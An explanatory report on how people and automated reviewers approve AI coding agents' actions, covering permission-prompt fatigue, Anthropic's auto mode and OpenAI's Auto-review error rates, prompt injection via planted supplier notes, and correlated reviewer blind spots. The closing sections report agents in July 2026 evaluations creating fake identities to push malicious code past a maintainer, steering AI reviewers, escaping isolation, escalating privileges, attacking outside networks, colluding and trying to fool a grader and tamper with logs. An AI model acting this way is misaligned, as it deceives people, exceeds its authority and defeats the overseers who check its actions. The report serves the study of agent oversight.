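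Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster. Fatigue cannot be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may have trusted the agent, skimmed the text or failed to understand the command, but Anthropic reports only their decisions.

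The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it and may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the command that replaced the real one had no connection to the task, so it should have been easier to notice than an agent's own mistake.

Anthropic makes the automated reviewer it compared with the testers, and published the result to support making that reviewer the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

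### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

The reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in this table follow from those totals.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
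| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer alone caught 89.0% of the commands, and the human tester alone caught 13.6%. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the reviewer would therefore have raised the share caught by 0.6 percentage points.

The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the reviewer missed. They caught 6 of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if they had refused them as often as other commands. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, and here they seem to have overlapped.

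A person could still be useful as a second check after the reviewer. The testers had to judge every prompt, whereas a person who saw only the cases the reviewer flagged as doubtful would have fewer decisions to make and more reason to take each one seriously. The study did not test that arrangement or compare how often the testers and the reviewer stopped harmless commands.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether a few people are reliably careful or many are occasionally careful. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to keep manual approval. In its March account of the reviewer, Anthropic conceded that switching to the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

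### Prompts in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine, so a high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

Many users take steps to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

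*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this behaviour to actual failures. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through automatically, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. It typically showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and even a short, familiar command can run a script the user has never seen.

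Many people believe they review more carefully than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

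The practitioners and Anthropic's testers were different groups, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, if nearly half of users read carefully, it is hard to see why only one tester in seven refused a clearly dangerous command.

Users try to pay more attention to riskier requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% said they looked harder at unexpected ones. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. That is reasonable for most files, but a majority also said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and someone who approves read requests with little scrutiny may grant that access without noticing.

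Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole gap.

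### Rules written in advance

If people approve too much in the moment, they might do better by deciding beforehand what to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were needed for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

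One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote rules for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, participants chose whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask first or could never do it. Actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

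| | Decided every action | Model decided first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Its adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

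The rules did little because most of them only deferred the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that those rules sent to them. Only 15 overreach actions ran because a rule allowed them. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked them all without interfering with the assigned tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, though participants could not have known when they wrote their rules that all of these actions would be overreach.

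Participants' stated preferences did not reliably predict their approvals either. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" was later asked to approve the matching overreach action, and in 24 of these they approved it.

When prompted, the rule-writers also approved each of the seven overreach actions more often, and it is unclear why. They saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them, so the groups did not face quite the same decisions. Writing the rules may also have made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling was a poor indicator of how much they blocked.

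Participants in this study could approve an extra action without making a mistake, because they played the agent's principal and a principal is free to authorise more than the original task. All 31 rule-writers who received the prompt let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many real travellers would welcome. The decision by 17 of 23 to let it read their private messages is harder to explain, although neither the messages nor the money was real. The percentages therefore show how well each arrangement kept the agent to its assigned task. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, every approval of the dangerous command was clearly wrong.

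Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. Without them, the gap between that group and the group that decided every action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits do not explain the result.

### Larger and rarer decisions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is a larger decision that comes up less often, and it describes the work in terms that a user can compare with the original request. Most of the 15 systems that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined ask users to approve single commands or calls instead of plans.

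The 39% suggests that people read plans, but not that they would catch a dangerous step in one. A user may reject a plan because it is too complicated or uses the wrong software, and Anthropic does not report why users rejected plans. It also did not repeat its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. A plan also cannot cover what happens after it is approved. If the agent reads a web page with planted instructions an hour later, the plan will not include the resulting action.

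Yan's study offers some evidence on whether showing people fewer prompts is enough. In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with only three legitimate ones. These participants saw far fewer prompts than the first group, which decided everything, and they should have refused most of them. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the first group did. But 18 prompts in a few minutes is too few to cause the fatigue that might build up over 50, so reducing prompts could help more in long sessions.

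Experienced users seem to be changing how they oversee agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions, in which these users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed wrong. Interrupting works well when an agent is spending hours on the wrong approach, but it is much less useful against a payment or a deletion, which may be over before anyone reacts.

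Companies are also dropping approvals. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, which means many would struggle to find out afterwards what went wrong.

### When the description is misleading

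The prompts discussed so far described the action accurately. In practice, a prompt may include the agent's own explanation, and after a prompt injection the agent may describe an action that an outsider requested as part of the user's task. A user who approves the action because the description matches their request has in effect become another confused deputy.

Bad descriptions can also come from a tool's supplier. Yan points out that no central authority checks whether the name and description of an MCP tool match what the tool does. Tools can also carry hints about whether they change or destroy anything, which according to Model Context Protocol (2026) help the client software decide whether to ask for confirmation. The supplier writes these hints too, so an incorrect one could lead the software to make the wrong decision about whether to ask the user.

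People rarely notice when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. People who saw a single notice about risks at the start reported something unusual in 8.6% of cases. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. Technical professionals did no better than anyone else. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so these percentages are approximate.

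The alerts helped most when participants could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the initial notice to 50% with the alert. In an email task, where checking took more effort, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants who missed the deception said the warnings had made them feel safer.

### Showing the action from a trusted record

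The fix is to fill the approval prompt with information from a source the agent cannot influence. The harness already has the exact tool call, and the Model Context Protocol has recommended since 2024 that client software show users a tool's inputs before calling it. Anthropic applies a similar principle to its automated reviewer, which does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval.

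Seeing the exact call is sometimes not enough to catch a dangerous action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the report, and the agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all correct, and the call doesn't show what the file contains. Hossain and colleagues also cite research on coding agents in which the action that ran differed from the one the user had approved, which is a reason to tie each approval to one exact action.

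In their design, a recorder outside the agent logs each call and its effects, and tracks which files the agent made from which data. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the tool, file and recipient taken from the record, and the combined effect of the calls. In this case, the effect shown is that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and is about to go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the logged events that support this description.

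Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
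| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organising those facts around the effect may also have helped, but the interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. The study also assumed that the stated effects were correct, although the monitoring software missed about a tenth of violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it separately.

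The better screens take about twice as long to read as the ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and few users would put up with that. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They had nothing to do except review, and half the requests were unsafe. Real users have other work to do and may go weeks without seeing a dangerous request, so they would probably catch fewer with any of the four screens. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software decide the clear cases and sending a person only those where the record is incomplete, with the missing evidence stated on the screen. They have not yet tested this with reviewers.

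## Does an automated reviewer do better, and is it independent?

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired or rush through prompts to get back to work, and in Anthropic's study it caught far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. But those commands were unrelated to the task. When an agent oversteps on its own, the action is usually related to the user's request, so the reviewer has to judge whether the request covers it.

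### Auto mode and Auto-review

The two best-known automated reviewers, Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex, compare a proposed action with what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

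Claude Code and Codex use the reviewer at different points. Claude Code first applies fixed rules that let routine actions run, then sends the rest to the reviewer. Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent keeps the same limits on files and network access as before, and the reviewer only replaces the person who would otherwise answer the agent's requests to exceed them.

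In both products, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and can look for a safer way to continue. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Auto mode has quickly become the normal way to use Claude Code. Anthropic made it the default for several paid plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that newer versions start in it on every plan. A project's settings file cannot turn it on, so a project downloaded from a stranger cannot switch the user to automated approval.

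### Why the agent does not review itself

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval gate as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run. Developers can also test and improve the approval policy more easily when a separate model applies it.

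Models are also lenient about their own recent work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate how correct or risky actions were. The models rated the same action more favorably when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a fresh conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. In a coding test, the chance that a model rated a working solution above a faulty one fell from 99% in a fresh conversation to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn.

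Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code had little effect on its leniency. The leniency seems to come from reviewing an action in the same conversation in which the model took it, so a separate reviewer with its own context should avoid most of it.

A fresh context is less useful if the reviewer also sees the agent's arguments for the action, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it earlier. An automated reviewer might believe that claim as easily as a person would, but it isn't evidence of what the user authorised, because it comes from the model whose judgement is in question.

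Anthropic shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and hides the agent's explanations and the results of those calls. When the company let the reviewer read everything, the reviewer caught less overreach. Showing it only the tool calls led it to miss the least overreach, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Removing the tool results can hide how the agent chose what to act on. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

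### Published error rates

A reviewer can block an action it should allow or miss one it should block. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures for both errors in spring 2026.

| Product and date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto mode, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% missed |
| Auto mode, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
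| Auto-review, April | Real requests to leave the sandbox, which users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic cases of overreach | 90.3% denied |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 99.3% denied |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from agents that really overstepped while trying to help. But with only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which a reviewer may well find harder to catch too.

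OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of the overreach cases it was tested on, but this does not show that it is better than Anthropic's, because the cases were synthetic and Trębacz and colleagues do not say how many there were. The result for prompt injection also depends on what the test includes, since the share denied fell from 99.3% to 90.2% when they added destructive deletions and data tampering. They write that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

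The 99.1% measures agreement with users, who approve almost everything. Some of the 0.9% that Auto-review denied may have been requests the users should have refused.

The sandbox keeps the number of reviews low. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts.

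Both companies have since changed their reviewers, so these rates describe the early versions.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Dangerous actions are rare, so even a reviewer with a low false-positive rate can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions were dangerous, a reviewer with Anthropic's March rates would block about 8 of them and miss about 2. It would also block 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40 harmless actions.

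Only about one block in six would therefore be correct. If *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous actions missed and *f* the share of harmless actions blocked, then

share of blocks that are correct = *d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*].

The table applies this with *m* = 0.17 and *f* = 0.004.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Blocked | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
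|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

Nobody has published a reliable figure for *d* in everyday work, so we can't tell much from a count of blocks about how much danger a reviewer has prevented. For example, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and considers this evidence that auto mode is useful there. It may be, but at the March rate, a session of 26 harmless actions would also have about a 10% chance of including a wrong block.

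The 40 wrong blocks are tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to continue. A stricter reviewer would be much more disruptive. Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages, a quick yes-or-no judgement and then a slower look at anything it flagged. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of real overreach, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, a reviewer without the second stage would catch about one more of them and block about 800 more harmless ones.

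### An approval that does not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as deleting something or overwriting a shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user's consent covered it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the existing history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

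The reviewer's instructions already say to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried to fix the remaining errors by rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Users don't state most of what they authorise, so a reviewer that required explicit consent for each step would block a lot of ordinary work.

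Models do better when the authorisation is explicit. For *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of authority changes. For instance, a refund might be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden once it is revoked. Two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. Qwen3Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Detecting harmful content is not enough, because an unauthorised refund looks just like an authorised one.

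### Why one study found 81% missed

The first independent test of auto mode produced a far worse result than Anthropic's. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were often vague. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In each case, the items the user had authorised it to change were mixed with similar ones it had to leave alone, such as a colleague's job. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe because they affected an item the user had not authorised it to change, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

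The main reason for the gap is the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 were bad enough for someone to notice during ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately tested the edge of what the user had authorised. A reviewer may also need the list of jobs to tell the user's job from a colleague's, but Anthropic removes the tool results that contain it. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not directly comparable and that theirs does not contradict Anthropic's.

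Auto mode's fixed rules also treated 93 of the 253 actions as routine, so the reviewer never saw them. These included 51 of the 115 unsafe actions that went through. Among the actions the reviewer saw, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. A stricter reviewer would therefore have helped little, since this one was already blocking so many safe actions.

The average also depends heavily on one type of task. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, partly because the agent often could not find the usual program and used another method. Without those tasks, the miss rate would have been 64%. The study tested only one agent model and the version of auto mode available in April. A language model judged which actions were unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

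The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but it is a reason for caution when giving an agent vague instructions in a place that also contains other people's work.

### Later tests

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It did so after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and held others back for a second test. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

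The attacks that Apollo held back are the better test, because Anthropic could not adjust the reviewer to them. The new version caught about half of the held-back attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of this set too, the new one missed about 8%. Anthropic did not report whether the new version also blocks more legitimate work.

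Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

These results are better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. Without any reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer, and Auto-review cut this by more than two thirds. The test also left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with about 4% of such scenarios being vulnerable. Willison wanted others to confirm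 this result because he had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026 and hoped to be proved wrong.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is a comparison with no connection to either company. It used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent on 682 coding tasks that could end in harm, and an OpenAI model as the reviewer in auto mode. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval, but the agent completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44.0% compared with 57.4%. Some of these differences may be due to the harness, because the runs without approval did not use Claude Code.

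Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to missing information. The same short command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the script it runs. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a disposable copy of the project and shows the reviewer what changed. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code with Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewer models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

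In another test, Caper's designers paired dangerous tasks with harmless ones that used identical requests and commands. The reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it could not see the commands' effects and 1.0% when it could. The designers ran these tests themselves, and none of the attackers adapted to Caper.

### Can a model review a similar model?

In each product, the reviewer comes from the same company as the agent. At launch, auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Auto-review's on GPT-5.4. A separate context makes the reviewer independent of the agent's conversation, but it may still share the agent's training data, methods and blind spots.

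Shared blind spots matter because an unauthorised action runs only if the agent proposes it and the reviewer then misses it:

*P*(unauthorised action runs) = *P*(agent proposes it) × *P*(reviewer misses it | agent proposed it).

The second factor covers only the mistakes the agent actually makes. If the reviewer is a similar model that tends to make the same mistakes, it will do worse on them than on examples from elsewhere. The same problem limits the benefit of adding a second reviewer. Two reviewers that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss 2.9% if their errors were independent, but still 17% if they missed the same ones.

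Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A reviewer model from another company should therefore help somewhat, though perhaps less as models improve.

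*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a second model improves review, using 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from another company, found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The study is small, and some of its records are of uncertain quality.

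A different reviewer can also add more wrong refusals than useful ones. Jing and colleagues tested models on 1,215 access requests whose correct answers came from the software that enforces access rules. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. Requiring approval from OpenAI's Safeguard model as well prevented this error, but of the 767 legitimate requests, Safeguard also rejected 171 that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed.

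These studies concern exam questions, planted errors and written access rules. None of them compares how well reviewers from the agent's own company and from another company catch the agent's overreach. Ji and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the reviewer probably used the same model at the time. Shared blind spots may have contributed to the high miss rate, but the reviewer also lacked information that any model would have needed.

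The agent and the reviewer are still likely to share some errors about what the user consented to. An agent that force-pushes after being asked to clean up has read the request too broadly, and a reviewer with similar training may do the same. Hiding the agent's explanation from the reviewer does not prevent this, because the reviewer can misread the user's words in the same way without it.

### The companies' warnings

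Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to check such changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review was misled into approving commands. OpenAI is fixing these cases but does not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions.

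Anthropic's auto mode now has "hard denies", which are actions that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks for them. Sending code or secrets to an outside party is one example. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add rules of their own. Because consent doesn't affect these decisions, the reviewer can't wrongly allow an action by mistaking a narrow approval for a broad one, but it still has to recognise that the action is a hard deny.

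## Have agents tried to get their own actions approved?

An approval gate protects people only if the agent leaves the decision to whoever operates the gate. In July 2026, agents in two evaluations tried to influence that decision. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, an agent invented people to support its malicious code. At OpenAI, agents targeted the software that scored their work.

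Both evaluations tested hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. The cases from ordinary use are milder. In those, agents widened their own permissions or asked for more than the task needed.

### A pull request with invented supporters

AISI's agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 first tried the permitted routes and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where developers share code. It chose a project there without properly checking whether the project was connected to the exercise. The project's maintainer was a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

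UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that submitted malicious code in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The agent could not accept the change itself, so it created several fake identities and used them to press for a maintainer's approval.

An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the change, and the run ended when the agent reached the limit on how much text it could process.

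The project had separation of duties, since the agent could propose a change but only a maintainer could accept it. The fake identities made it look as if several people had independently judged the proposal, which a busy maintainer might well rely on, but they gave the agent no extra permissions. The attempt failed because people read the code and saw that it was malicious.

Anthropic examined eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had overstepped. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them, Mythos 5 expected an AI model to review its code and tried to steer the review.

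Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and UK AISI considers the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. The institute had not previously seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

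### The conditions of AISI's test

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs, but this is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent pursuing a single line of activity.

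The test conditions were unusual too. AISI had left the internet open to let agents download tools, so the agents did not have to break out of a sandbox to reach real people. It had also turned off the cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

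Some tasks also mistakenly prohibited agents from using the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. In some other runs, the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed, so the mistake does not explain every case.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid manipulating people. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed these instructions.

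UK AISI points out that the public cannot get these models in the configurations it tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers built into the generally available Claude Fable 5.

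AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

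### OpenAI's agents and their grader

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of difficult tasks that require exploiting a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used a shared software store to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

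Agents had already gained administrator rights over the software store on 26 June by exploiting a flaw, which is privilege escalation in the strict sense. OpenAI had rebuilt the store and revoked the agents' credentials by 8 July, but agents regained internet access that same day. A team at OpenAI had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the messages were.

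The agents were trying to get the grader, the program that scores each answer, to accept their work. A grader judges finished work and an approval gate holds up a proposed action, but an agent may have a similar reason to influence either. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They inferred from ExploitGym's public code that the grader would also check how they had found it, so many continued to attack Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores.

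OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spend a total of six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then worked together for several days to make the scorer accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs.

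According to OpenAI, agents also attacked its own networks from 13 July. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster and reached cloud secrets. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity the same day, and the company began to stop the evaluation.

The outside investigation doesn't provide a check on this last episode, because Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to 13 July.

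Agents also looked to one another for permission. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents can be manipulated by goals that other agents pass on. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face, so it could not authorise the action. The lock agent in Ji and colleagues' smart home made a similar mistake when it treated another agent's request as the owner's.

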